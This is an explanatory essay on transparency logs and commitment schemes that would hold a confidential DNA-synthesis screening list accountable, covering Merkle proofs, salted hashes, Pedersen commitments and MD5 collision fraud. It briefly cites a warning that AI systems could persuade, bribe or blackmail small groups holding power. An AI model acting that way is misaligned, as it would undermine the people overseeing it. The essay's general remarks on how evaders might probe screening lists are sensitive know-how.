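# Accountability logs for approvals whose contents must stay confidential

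## Approval logs and the reasons an approval may have to stay secret

An approval log is a public record with an entry for each approval that an authority issues. An approval is a signed statement that clears a particular document for use. The log's design exposes anyone who later removes or alters an entry. Computer scientists call this a transparency log, and browsers have relied on such logs for years to monitor the companies that vouch for websites. Approvals are harder to check when the approved document must stay confidential, because outsiders have to judge the authority from whatever the log can hold in the document's place.

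Suppose AI systems operate many DNA synthesisers, machines that build DNA from a typed sequence, and an authority writes one safety specification for all of them. A safety specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what a system must never do. Here it is a list of forbidden sequences. The authority signs the list with a secret cryptographic key. Every synthesiser stores the matching public key, uses it to check the signature, and does not run under any list that lacks a valid signature.

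The example is hypothetical, though governments have begun to move in its direction. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that a US government policy issued on 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesisers from officially approved suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. NIST, the federal standards institute, is responsible for making this work. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), urges Congress to extend the rules beyond federally funded science. The authority in the example goes further than the American scheme, which approves suppliers, by approving the list itself.

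### Specifications, proofs and the power to sign

The example draws on two proposals for controlling advanced AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that safety-critical AI systems should carry a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs change its surroundings. A safety specification states which of those changes are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least puts an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. They prefer this to testing alone because testers can miss a serious failure and have no rigorous measure of what they missed.

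Dalrymple and colleagues discuss DNA synthesis twice. In the more ambitious version, an AI "bioengineering agent" verifies, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound, which requires a world model relating molecular structure to disease. The simpler version is a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They count this among the tasks that need no complex specification or world model, and a list of forbidden sequences fits that description because the machine only has to compare each order with the list. But the proof covers only the listed sequences, so a dangerous sequence missing from the list would pass.

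In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose enforcement through secure hardware, which they call a provable contract. The hardware checks an action against a formal specification before the action happens, so a DNA synthesiser, for example, would not run without a proof of safety. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard, and they cite a checker for the Metamath proof system that is 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI system can therefore write the proof, as long as a small trusted device checks it. The device would erase its own cryptographic keys if it detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that some of the components do not exist yet.

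If machines will do only what a specification allows, who signs it matters a great deal. Suppose an official removes one entry from the list of prohibited sequences and signs the shorter version. Every synthesiser in the field would accept it, and every proof of compliance would still be mathematically correct. The official could also add a harmless sequence to shut down a competitor's product or an unwelcome line of research. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a programme of the British research agency ARIA, makes the general point that trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them as proof search and verification scale up.

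The people who sign approvals can also be pressured. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that AI systems could persuade, bribe or blackmail the members of any small group that holds too much power, and that corporations have become increasingly good at capturing their regulators. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) names regulatory capture as a challenge for DNA screening policy. Power is already concentrated in this way, on a small scale, in SecureDNA, a system that synthesiser operators use to check orders against a database of hazards. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) calls the foundation that runs it the "singular root of trust". The foundation generates the secret key behind the database, creates the top-level certificates, handles requests for further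 certificates and releases the software.

One remedy is Tegmark and Omohundro's "meta-contract", a set of formal rules for how anyone may create or change a contract, for instance by a vote. Such rules limit who can alter the list of forbidden sequences, but a majority can still vote for a bad list. Dalrymple and colleagues cite outside scrutiny as a benefit of their approach, since observers and regulators can audit and debate a concrete specification. They add that democratic oversight is impossible where developers keep their procedures secret from the public. Their argument assumes that the public may read the specification. A list of forbidden sequences may have to stay secret, and the log then has to make up for some of the lost scrutiny.

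### How a transparency log works

A log is built from hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces hashes of 32 bytes. Changing one letter of the file completely changes its hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a protocol for logging website certificates. The protocol arranges hashes in a Merkle tree, a branching structure in which each node above the bottom row is the hash of the nodes directly beneath it.

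Suppose the authority has logged four approvals, A1 to A4. Writing H for the hash and ‖ for joining end to end, the log operator computes:

```
a = H(0 ‖ A1)    b = H(0 ‖ A2)    c = H(0 ‖ A3)    d = H(0 ‖ A4)

g = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b)                  h = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d)

                 root = H(1 ‖ g ‖ h)
```

The leading 0 marks an entry and the leading 1 an inner node, so that nobody can pass one off as the other. The operator then signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. This signed tree root commits the operator to all four approvals. If someone alters A2, then b, g and the root all change, and the root no longer matches the signed value.

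A laboratory with a copy of A3 can now confirm that the approval is in the log without downloading the rest of the log. It asks for an inclusion proof, which consists of d and g, the two values it cannot compute itself. It computes c from its copy of A3, h from c and d, and the root from g and h, then checks that the result matches the signed root. To fake this proof for an approval not in the tree, a forger would have to find two different inputs with the same hash.

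Such proofs stay small because doubling the number of entries in the log adds only one value to the proof. For a log of a million approvals, a proof contains 20 values. *Right to History* (2026), a design that applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents, cites a finding by the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach that 3 kilobytes of proof are enough for a log of 80 million events.

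A consistency proof shows that the log only grew. Suppose a journalist saved the signed root when the log held three approvals. The tree is lopsided with three entries, and its root is H(1 ‖ g ‖ c). The operator now supplies g, c and d. The journalist computes the old root from g and c, and the new root from all three values. If both match the roots the operator signed, the first three approvals are unchanged and in the same order in the new tree. If the operator had replaced one of them or inserted another between them, no set of values would produce both signed roots. The proof uses only hashes, so the journalist reads none of the approvals. An authority can therefore log a fingerprint of a document (or a commitment, a more careful form of fingerprint) instead of the document.

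The submitter, here the authority or a synthesiser's manufacturer, sends approvals to the log operator. The operator adds them to the tree and returns a signed timestamp, a receipt that becomes evidence against the operator if the entry never appears. MIT's *6.824 Certificate Transparency FAQ*, written for a computer science course, distinguishes two parties that check the log. An auditor asks for inclusion proofs, remembers the last signed root it saw, and demands a consistency proof for each new one. A monitor reads the entries and looks for any that should not be there. In the DNA example, software inside each synthesiser could do the auditing, and a university biosafety group might act as monitor. Even with these checks, a dishonest operator can show different people different contents, and an authority can bypass the log unless the devices refuse unlogged signatures.

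Certificate Transparency is the working model for approval logs. A website identifies itself to a browser with a certificate signed by a certification authority, and an authority that makes a mistake or becomes corrupt can sign a certificate for an impostor. The scheme makes authorities enter their certificates in public logs. According to Certificate Transparency's overview, Safari and Chrome require at least two signed timestamps per certificate. Laurie and colleagues are clear that logs let the owner of a name discover a false certificate and have it revoked, but do not prevent it from being issued. Running a log has become easier. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025), from the nonprofit certification authority Let's Encrypt, describes a newer design that handles huge logs with comparatively modest resources, and Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* lists only logs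 of that design as still in operation. Although the scheme is meant to make the contents of every certificate public, doing so has caused a problem by exposing the names of private servers.

Laurie and colleagues note that the mechanism would work for any binary data, and other designers have adopted it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a similar log for the records of an AI system that assesses grant applications. An applicant's representative could check that the agency ran the approved model with the approved scoring rubric, without the agency disclosing the model.

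Monitoring is harder when the logged approvals are confidential. MIT can spot a false certificate for one of its own domain names because it can read the certificate and knows which ones it requested. A biosafety group that finds a log entry for a list it may not open learns only that the authority approved something on a certain day. It cannot tell whether an item has been removed from the list. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of log-based transparency, treats "sanitisation", or processing data to make it fit for release, as a standard stage of such systems. Sanitisation can take place before the information enters the log, so that even trusted auditors never see the original data, or afterwards, so that different people see different amounts. The better choice for an approval depends on why its content is sensitive.

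### Four reasons for secrecy

A state may have classified the document. Tegmark and Omohundro mention the rules for launching a nuclear weapon, which military personnel follow from complex classified manuals. If secure hardware enforced those rules, as they propose, the machine-readable version would presumably stay classified too. A government might also classify content that is not dangerous in itself. It might add a sequence to the DNA list because its intelligence services had learned of a foreign weapons programme, and publishing the sequence would reveal what they knew. Classification also restricts access by nationality. Ammann reports that timely international consensus on a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI has become less likely, which makes it more plausible that separate national authorities would maintain the lists. A synthesiser sold abroad could then contain a list that the buyer's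 own government is not allowed to read.

Other documents could teach readers how to cause harm. A list of forbidden sequences, for example, shows readers which sequences somebody thought worth forbidding. Specialists disagree about how much this matters. The SecureDNA team told Sherman and colleagues that keeping the database secret was not very important, in part because public documents already describe most known hazards. The team was concerned about the relatively few hazards that researchers had newly discovered. Sherman and colleagues still regard secrecy as an important goal, though they observe that much simpler designs would be possible without it. If the SecureDNA team is right, only a small part of such a list would teach an expert anything new.

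That does not make the remainder safe to publish, because a list also shows how to get around the safeguard. Hazardous sequences have more functional variants than any database can hold, so SecureDNA's curators include only a selection. Anyone who knew the selection could escape detection more easily, so the system changes it periodically. Facts about a list can also help an evader. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets "strategic ambiguity" as a goal for 2030, so that policies and disclosures leave a bad actor unsure which suppliers might let an order through. A public log showing which supplier still used last year's list would defeat that aim even if it revealed no sequences.

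Protecting trade secrets is the most ordinary reason to keep an approval secret. SecureDNA allows a biosafety officer to grant a customer an exemption for certain listed sequences. These exemptions are approvals, and competitors could learn from a public log of them what each laboratory was working on. Claims of trade secrecy deserve the most suspicion, since the party making them often gains from avoiding scrutiny. Hicks observes that companies are extremely reluctant to disclose anything they can call commercially confidential, and describes how Uber cited privacy to hinder drivers who wanted information about the system that governed their work.

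These reasons lead to different answers about who may read an approval and when the secrecy can end.

| Reason for secrecy | Who may read the content | How long it must stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| State classification | People whom that state has cleared | Until the state declassifies it, which can take decades |
| Content that teaches harm | A few vetted specialists | Until the knowledge is public anyway or a defence exists, and possibly for good |
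| Content that shows how to evade the safeguard | Those who write and test the safeguard | Until the authority replaces the list |
| Trade secrets | The authority, and reviewers under a duty of confidence | Until the information loses its commercial value |

A single approval can fall under several rows. When SecureDNA's curators change the selection of variants, the old selection loses most of its value to an evader, but the fixed entries beside it remain as sensitive as before. If an authority signs both as one document, it has to keep the whole document secret for as long as the most sensitive line requires, including the parts that anyone can find in a library. It could instead sign the parts separately and release each one when it no longer needs to be secret, but outsiders would then see how many parts there are and how often each one changes.

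## What an outsider needs to be able to check

Anyone watching a log of confidential approvals can at least count and date the entries. Whether that helps hold the authority to account depends on what accountability involves. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor, here the authority, has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to bad publicity. Someone other than the forum may impose these consequences. For example, audit offices usually expose waste and leave parliament to act on it. But Bovens argues that if there is no possibility of consequences, the actor is merely providing information.

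Transparency, meaning the provision of information, helps accountability but is not enough for it, because no particular body has to examine what an authority publishes. Hicks, in a survey of log-based systems, observes that the operator of a faulty system often knows about the fault but has little incentive to fix it, while the people the system harms have the incentive but cannot show that it is to blame. A public record could give them evidence, but they would still need somewhere to take it, such as a court or a regulator. Hicks therefore advises designers to start from the purpose that transparency is supposed to serve.

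In the DNA example, a university biosafety group could monitor the log and publish its suspicions, but it could not compel the authority to reply. A parliamentary committee could summon the authority's director. If the law allowed it, synthesiser makers could ship machines that no longer accept the authority's key. Browser makers already have that power over the companies that vouch for websites. Hicks (2022) points out in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* that anyone can monitor the certificate logs, but effectively only the browser makers can act on what they find. DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, went bankrupt soon after hackers broke into it and browsers stopped accepting its certificates.

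### Deep and shallow secrets

Nobody can question an approval without knowing that it exists. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) distinguishes deep government secrets from shallow ones, developing a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele first drew for private disputes. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that outsiders cannot learn about it, check it or influence it. It is shallow when ordinary citizens know that the government is withholding something and have some ability to estimate what it is. For example, photographs of prisoner abuse are a shallow secret if the public knows that an agency has them and won't release them, but a deep one if nobody outside suspects that they exist.

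The difference matters because most ways of getting information from governments work only on shallow secrets. Someone who files a freedom of information request has to describe the record they want, and someone who sues has to know of a grievance. Pozen also finds deep secrecy much harder to justify. For example, officials may need privacy to speak frankly, but they can keep what they said secret and still let the public know that they met.

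An authority that logs a commitment to each approval reveals that the approval exists. A commitment is a published value that fixes a document without revealing it, and the authority can later open it to prove what the document was. Pozen describes an older device with a similar effect, Sweden's official register of government documents, which lists items even if officials refuse to release them. A log of commitments is a register of this kind in which nobody can secretly remove an entry or swap the document behind it.

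Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how early. A bare commitment does not make the secret completely shallow, because everyone knows that an approval exists but nobody outside can estimate its content.

Suppose the authority logs one hidden approval every January. The entry helps outsiders hold the authority to account, even though they already knew that a list of forbidden sequences existed and would have guessed that it changed from time to time. A member of parliament can demand the seventh entry by number, which is harder for an agency to dismiss than a request for any recent changes. If somebody uses a synthesiser to make a dangerous virus in June, investigators can insist that the authority open the January entry. The authority cannot substitute a better list written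 after the event, because it would not match the commitment.

The public cannot tell from an annual entry whether the approval contains something unexpected. Pozen discusses the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans knew that their country was at war and that some military plans were secret, but nothing they knew would have led them to suspect such experiments. Likewise, if the January list exempts a military laboratory from every prohibition, the public knows there is a new list but not that it contains the exemption. The law professor Condon warns that people pay too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct.

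Now suppose the same authority, after years of logging one entry each January, logs forty in one week of March. Outsiders cannot read the entries, but they can tell that something has happened. Scientists may have discovered a new family of hazards, the authority may have exempted forty companies after a lobbying campaign, or a clerk may have corrected forty typing errors. Journalists can compare the date with other events, such as an outbreak or a change of minister, and a committee can ask the director which explanation is right. Pozen notes that even minor disclosures about a deep secret can be illuminating once people piece them together. Adversaries can do this too, and someone hoping to evade the screening would learn that the list had just changed.

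The forty entries stand out only because outsiders know what a normal year looks like, and the authority controls how many entries it makes. It could put all forty changes into one document, or log meaningless entries every day. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* discusses the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that people who expect publicity may write evasive and uninformative reports. Counting entries is therefore useful only if a public rule specifies what needs its own entry. The first reform principle in *Secret Law* (2018) is "No Secrets About the Scope of Secret Law", and an authority that followed it would publish its rules for what goes into the log.

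It also matters when outsiders find out. Pozen argues that a disclosure reduces a secret's depth more if outsiders can still influence the decision. If synthesisers adopt a list as soon as the authority signs it, a committee can only ask about it afterwards. A week's delay between logging and use would give the committee time to ask first, but would leave a newly discovered hazard unblocked for that week.

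### Five checks

A committee that wants to question the director needs some facts that do not come from the director. Five checks would supply them.

| Check | Question in the DNA example | Does anyone have to read the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Is every approval that the authority has given in the log? | No |
| Integrity | Has anyone altered or back-dated a logged approval? | No |
| Correspondence | Is the logged list the one that the synthesisers are using? | No, though a machine has to process it |
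| Compliance | Does the approval follow the authority's declared rules? | It depends on the rule |
| Adequacy | Is the list good enough to prevent the harm? | Yes, for any thorough answer |

Nobody can tell from the log alone whether it is complete, since a missing approval leaves no trace there. The evidence has to come from the synthesisers, which must reject any list without proof that it was logged. Inspectors could test this by having the authority sign a harmless list, keeping it out of the log and submitting it to a synthesiser.

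The check fails on devices that don't require certificates to be logged. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes such a gap. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Fina, a Croatian certification authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the programs that make these lookups do not, so Fina could have left the twelve out of the logs without those programs rejecting them. Fina did log them, and Cloudflare calls the detection lucky.

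An outsider can check the log's integrity with inclusion and consistency proofs. These also expose back-dating, because a signed root saved in March does not cover an entry added in November, whatever date the authority writes on it. They do not show that an entry is true. Hicks's survey gives the example of a business that logs its own salary figures. If the business enters false figures, the log preserves them and every calculation based on them still runs correctly.

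To check that the log corresponds to the list a synthesiser holds, an inspector can have the machine compute the matching value from its list and compare that value with the log entry, without seeing any sequences. The inspector still has to trust the machine, because a synthesiser could report one list and apply another. Volkswagen did something similar, as Hicks recalls in the 2022 paper, when it developed software that detected when its cars were being tested and changed their performance. Tamper-resistant hardware makes such deception harder, but if every unit has the same design, an attacker who breaks one may obtain the key that makes the reports believable, and so discredit the reports from every unit.

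How an outsider can check compliance depends on what the authority has promised. If it has promised that two officials will approve every list, each can sign with a separate key, and anyone can check the log for both signatures. Separate keys would also reduce what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, the difficulty of finding out who in a large organisation contributed what to a decision. But the authority may also have promised that the list will include every sequence in a published catalogue of dangerous pathogens, in which case a person or program has to compare the catalogue with the secret list.

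Cryptographers can sometimes prove the result of such a comparison without revealing anything else. In the 2022 paper, Hicks objects that a bare pass or fail explains little about borderline cases and leaves little room to dispute the rule itself. If the catalogue omits a pathogen, a list that omits the same pathogen still passes.

A specialist would judge adequacy by reading the list, looking for missing hazards and trying to design variants that it fails to catch. Outsiders could learn a little without reading the list, by ordering sequences and seeing which ones a machine refuses. But each order tests only one sequence, and anybody planning to evade the screening could run the same test. Adequacy also depends on value judgements, such as how many harmless orders a list may block for each dangerous one it stops, so specialists who have read the same list may still disagree. Without some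 check on the list's content, an authority could sign a blank list, log it on time and install it in every synthesiser, and it would pass the checks for completeness, integrity and correspondence.

### Who would do the checking

Sceptics doubt that anyone would run these checks. In *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?*, Etzioni (2016) argues that transparency is overvalued and can do only a limited part of what its advocates expect, and that most citizens lack the skills, time or energy to evaluate data about public institutions. Ferry and Eckersley (2015), in *Accountability and Transparency*, broadly agree. According to Hicks's survey, they found that accountability weakened when the government stopped formal audits of English local authorities and required them to publish datasets instead, but that in countries where official audits are corrupt, publication can help citizens bypass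 the auditors.

Confidential approvals offer little of that benefit, because citizens cannot read what the auditors have read. Fox (2007), in *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability*, calls transparency "opaque" when the published information does not reveal how an institution behaves, and a log of bare commitments mostly fits that description. The British evidence suggests using such a log to support official inspectors rather than to reduce their number. Hicks sees such a use in the oversight of British police requests for telecommunications data, where the official auditor visits a limited number of offices and better logs could help it check more.

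Outsiders can miss a problem even when the log entries are readable. Fina's certificates began to appear in public logs in February 2024, but Cloudflare did not notice them for about eighteen months, although it operates certificate logs and runs a monitoring service for its customers. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters could not pick out suspicious certificates from the many it manages, and it had not turned on alerts for all its own domains because they were so noisy. In early September 2025, it also mishandled two private warnings from outsiders. Reports then appeared on public mailing lists on 3 September. One of them, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), pointed out that three of the certificates were still valid. Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

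Monitors of a secret list would depend on other people to notice its errors. If the authority blocked a company's harmless product, the company would notice the refused orders and have good reason to complain. But if the authority left a dangerous sequence off the list, no customer would be refused, so nobody would have a reason to look for the error.

The sceptics' case is weaker when someone with a strong reason to check the log appears only later. For years the British Post Office made the people who ran its branches cover losses recorded by Horizon, its accounting system, or face prosecution. It had a log of known errors in Horizon and did not disclose the contents. English law presumed that computer evidence was reliable, and no single defendant had the means to show otherwise. In the 2022 paper, Hicks recounts how the branch managers eventually pooled their money and evidence in a group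 lawsuit, which forced disclosures that established Horizon's unreliability. Public commitments to each version of the error log would have let the managers identify which records to demand and check that the Post Office handed over the originals, though not see what the errors were beforehand.

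## Logging a hash instead of the document

When an authority cannot publish a list of forbidden sequences, it can log the list's hash instead. The hash stops the authority from secretly replacing the list later, but on its own it may do little to keep the list confidential. Cryptographers use commitments to both prevent secret replacement and hide the contents.

### Hiding and binding

*Commitment Schemes and Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Damgård and Nielsen, 2008) compares a commitment to a note in a padlocked box. The authority writes down its decision, locks the note in the box and gives the box away, but keeps the key. The authority can no longer change the note, and nobody else can read it until the authority hands over the key.

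On a computer, a public function replaces the box. It combines the document m with a random value r to give the commitment C = commit(r, m), which the authority publishes. To open C, the authority publishes m and r, and anyone can rerun the function and compare the result with C.

Hiding means C reveals nothing useful about the document. In the test for hiding, an opponent names any two documents of equal length, and the authority commits to one of them, chosen by coin toss, and shows the opponent C. The scheme hides if the opponent cannot pick the right document noticeably more than half the time. Binding means nobody can find a C with two valid openings, (r, m) and (r′, m′), to different documents. Damgård and Nielsen allow a cheater a "negligible" chance of success, one that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial as the scheme's keys get longer.

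A bare hash H(m) is binding because opening it to two different files would require both to have the same hash. But it fails the hiding test because the opponent can hash both documents and see which result equals C. The same attack works on any commitment made without randomness.

### Guessing a list from its hash

A real guesser has more than two candidates to try, but computers hash quickly. Suppose the list holds 10 sequences, and everyone knows the 100 sequences from which the authority could have chosen them. This is not far-fetched, since public documents describe most known hazards. The number of possible lists is

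```
100! / (10! × 90!)  ≈  1.7 × 10^13
```

One powerful graphics card can compute roughly 10^10 hashes a second on short files, so the guesser can try every possibility in about half an hour.

That figure assumes a fixed order and format, such as alphabetical order with one sequence per line. If the authority secretly shuffled the list, there would be 3.6 million times as many files to try, which would take the same card about 200 years but a thousand cards only ten weeks. Authorities also have good reason to fix the format, because everyone who later checks the hash must start from exactly the same bytes.

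With a list this long, nobody could try every way of choosing 1,000 sequences from 10,000, but someone who has seen last year's list only needs to guess the changes. If the authority replaced one sequence, there are 1,000 possible removals and 9,000 possible additions, or 9 million combinations, which the card can test in a thousandth of a second. A biosafety group that knew the old list could use the same method to catch an official quietly deleting an entry. The public might want a bare hash to reveal such changes, but it would also reveal them to people who want to evade the screening.

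The usual remedy is a salt, a random secret value that the authority puts in front of the document before hashing:

```
C = H(r ‖ m)        r = 128 random bits
```

There are 2^128 possible salts, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a guesser would have to try every one to test a single candidate list against C. That would take the graphics card about 10^21 years. The authority keeps the salt secret until it opens the commitment, and draws a new one for each approval. If it reused a salt, identical lists would have identical commitments, and opening one approval would reveal the salt guessers need to test candidate lists against the others.

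The salt must also have a fixed length. Otherwise the authority could later claim that the salt was longer and the document shorter than they really were. The combined bytes, and therefore the hash, would be the same, but the first forbidden sequence would be counted as salt and left off the list.

Hashing each sequence separately would let the authority open one entry without the rest, but without salts it is much less secure than hashing the whole list. A guesser could test the 100 candidates one at a time instead of having to get all ten sequences right at once, which cuts the search from 1.7 × 10^13 hashes to 100. Hashed website names have the same weakness. Using one secret salt for all ten entries prevents this guessing until the authority opens an entry and reveals the salt. Anyone comparing two versions of the list could also see which hashes had changed. Giving each entry its own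 fresh salt solves both problems, though outsiders can still count the entries.

### Pedersen commitments and long-lived secrets

A salted hash hides the list only from people with limited computing power. The example has about 2^44 possible lists and 2^128 salts, or 2^172 combinations. A 256-bit hash has 2^256 possible values, so a wrong list will almost certainly not match C with any salt. Someone who could try every combination would find a single match and learn the list. Damgård and Nielsen call this kind of protection computational hiding. Under perfect hiding, commitments to any two documents have exactly the same probability distribution, so unlimited computing power gives the observer no advantage.

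Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, describes a commitment with perfect hiding. It uses two large prime numbers, p and q, where q divides p − 1, and two public numbers g and h from the group of q numbers that repeated multiplication by g generates modulo p. To commit to a number s, the authority draws a random t between 0 and q − 1 and publishes

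```
C = g^s · h^t  mod p
```

For a long document, s can be the document's hash, reduced modulo q. The random t serves as the salt, and the authority opens C by publishing the document and t.

As an example with small numbers, let p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3. If s = 5 and t = 4, the authority computes 2^5 × 3^4 = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23, so C = 16. But s = 7 and t = 1 also give 16, and every other possible value of s gives 16 with exactly one value of t. An observer who sees 16 therefore learns nothing about s, however long they calculate.

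The same fact seems to let the authority cheat by opening 16 as 7 instead of 5. To do so it has to find the matching t, and Pedersen proves that anyone with two openings can compute the exponent that turns g into h:

```
log_g h = (s − s′) / (t′ − t)  mod q
```

Here that gives an exponent of 8, and 2^8 does leave a remainder of 3. Finding such an exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which nobody knows how to solve efficiently on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. So the scheme binds only a committer with limited computing power. When s is the hash of a document, binding also depends on the hash function.

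The authority should not generate the public numbers alone. If it picked a secret x and set h = g^x, it could open any commitment as any list. Pedersen suggests leaving the choice to a trusted centre, or to several participants who use a coin-flipping protocol so that none of them controls the result.

Pedersen commitments also let an authority that renews an approval prove that its contents haven't changed. If C and C′ contain the same s, the authority needs to reveal only r = t − t′, because C/C′ then equals h^r. Outsiders would learn that this January's list was the same as last January's, and nothing else about it. With salted hashes, the authority would have to open both commitments or construct a much more complicated proof.

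No commitment scheme of this kind can make both hiding and binding unconditional, and Damgård and Nielsen give a short proof. Suppose C is a commitment to list A. If hiding is unconditional, some random value must also open C as list B, because otherwise an observer with unlimited time could rule out B. An authority with unlimited time could then find that value and open C as B, so binding is not unconditional.

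If a secret must last decades, hiding should arguably be the unconditional property, rather than binding. Anyone can copy a public log today and attack it in 2060, and once they have read a document, the authority cannot make it secret again. Weak binding is easier to repair. Before attackers can exploit the weakness, the authority uses a stronger scheme to log a new commitment to both the document and its old random value. When it opens the two commitments, it must produce one document that fits both, and it chose that document while the old scheme was still binding. Pedersen commitments will need such a replacement if anyone builds a large quantum computer, which could break their binding by solving the discrete logarithm problem, but the documents behind the old entries would stay hidden.

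Cryptographic assumptions can weaken with little warning. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, developed the attack in about 60 hours. The attack cut the estimated work of breaking the scheme's middle size from 2^150 to 2^108 operations, reducing a margin that designers had counted on by a factor of about four trillion. That much work is still impractical, and the result does not affect hash functions. An authority that prefers salted hashes for their simplicity can at least use a 256-bit salt. A quantum computer could in theory search all 128-bit salts in about 2^64 steps, but would need about 2^128 steps for 256-bit salts.

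### How to cheat with a valid commitment

A dishonest authority can mislead people with a commitment without breaking it. In January it could log two commitments, one to a strict list and one to a lenient list, and give the synthesisers the lenient one. After an outbreak it would open the strict list, which was in the log on the right date. The defence is to number the entries, tie each synthesiser to one of them by number, and require the authority to eventually open every entry, including any it withdrew. IETF's *VTL* (2026), an independent draft and not a standard, describes a way to make the numbering strict. A log operator closes a batch of records at the end of each interval, hashes them all, and seals the batch with a serial number and a statement that it is closed. An authority using such a log could not add a convenient entry to last month's batch.

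The authority might also lose the salt, or claim to have lost it. Nobody could then open the commitment, even with the right list. Giving copies to several custodians would help, but each of them could leak the salt. Pedersen designed his commitments for a safer arrangement in which, for example, any three of five custodians can recover a secret, but any two learn nothing about it. The authority picks a random quadratic curve whose value at zero is the salt, then gives custodian 1 the curve's value at 1, custodian 2 its value at 2, and so on. Any three of these values determine the curve, and so the salt, while any two fit every possible salt equally well. The authority also publishes commitments to the curve's coefficients, so each custodian can check their share without consulting the others.

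The mathematics cannot force an authority to open a commitment, so the rules have to set a deadline and a consequence for missing it. For example, synthesiser makers could stop accepting the authority's key. If custodians hold the document as well as the shares of its salt, they can open the commitment without the authority's help, but this raises further questions about whom to trust.

An authority could also commit to a file of gibberish and, years later, blame a forgotten format or a faulty disk, because a commitment doesn't show whether the file is readable. The remedy is to declare the format publicly and have someone open the file on the day of logging. This could be a cleared reviewer, or a synthesiser that recomputes the commitment from its own copy of the file and won't run if it can't parse it.

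One way to cheat is to use a broken hash function. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, published on 30 November 2007, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger claimed to have predicted the result with a Sony PlayStation 3. To avoid influencing voters, they said they would publish only the hash of a PDF that named the winner, and release the PDF after the election. They computed the hash with MD5, which was still widely used although researchers had found collisions (different files with the same hash) in 2004.

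They explained the trick further down the same web page. They had prepared twelve PDFs with the same hash, each naming a different winner. They showed ten, including the files for Barack Obama, John McCain and Paris Hilton, and held back two. Whoever won, they could probably have produced a matching prediction and thrown the others away.

MD5 reads a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each one. Stevens and his colleagues could calculate random-looking blocks for two different documents that brought MD5 to the same state. If everything after those blocks was identical, the hashes were identical too. They hid the blocks in an image that the PDF did not display. They paired documents this way, then paired the resulting groups, until all twelve had the same hash. This took eleven collisions, each calculated in less than two days on one PlayStation and an ordinary PC. Every file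 contained only one candidate's name, so somebody who inspected a single PDF could not tell that eleven others had the same hash.

Simpson (2007) called the demonstration a "parlor trick" in *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, a message to a cryptography mailing list. When it was objected that the fault lay with PDF and not with MD5, de Weger answered that any format with room for a few random blocks would have worked. The team soon had a more serious example, described in *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2012). They created two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one for an ordinary website and one for a certification authority that they controlled. A commercial certification authority signed the website's certificate, and the same signature was valid on the other certificate.

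An approval authority could use the same method to show a committee a strict list and send the synthesisers a lenient one, under one signature and one log entry. A salt would not prevent this, because the authority chooses the salt. A long salt could even make the fraud easier, because the random blocks could be hidden in it. The authority should have to use a hash function with no known collisions, such as SHA-256 or SHA-3, a plain format with no invisible parts, and a short salt of fixed length. It should also replace the hash function before it fails. Stevens and his colleagues predicted in 2007 that SHA-1, MD5's successor, would probably fail too, and a team that included Stevens published the first SHA-1 collision ten years later.

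### Anthropic's vulnerability ledger

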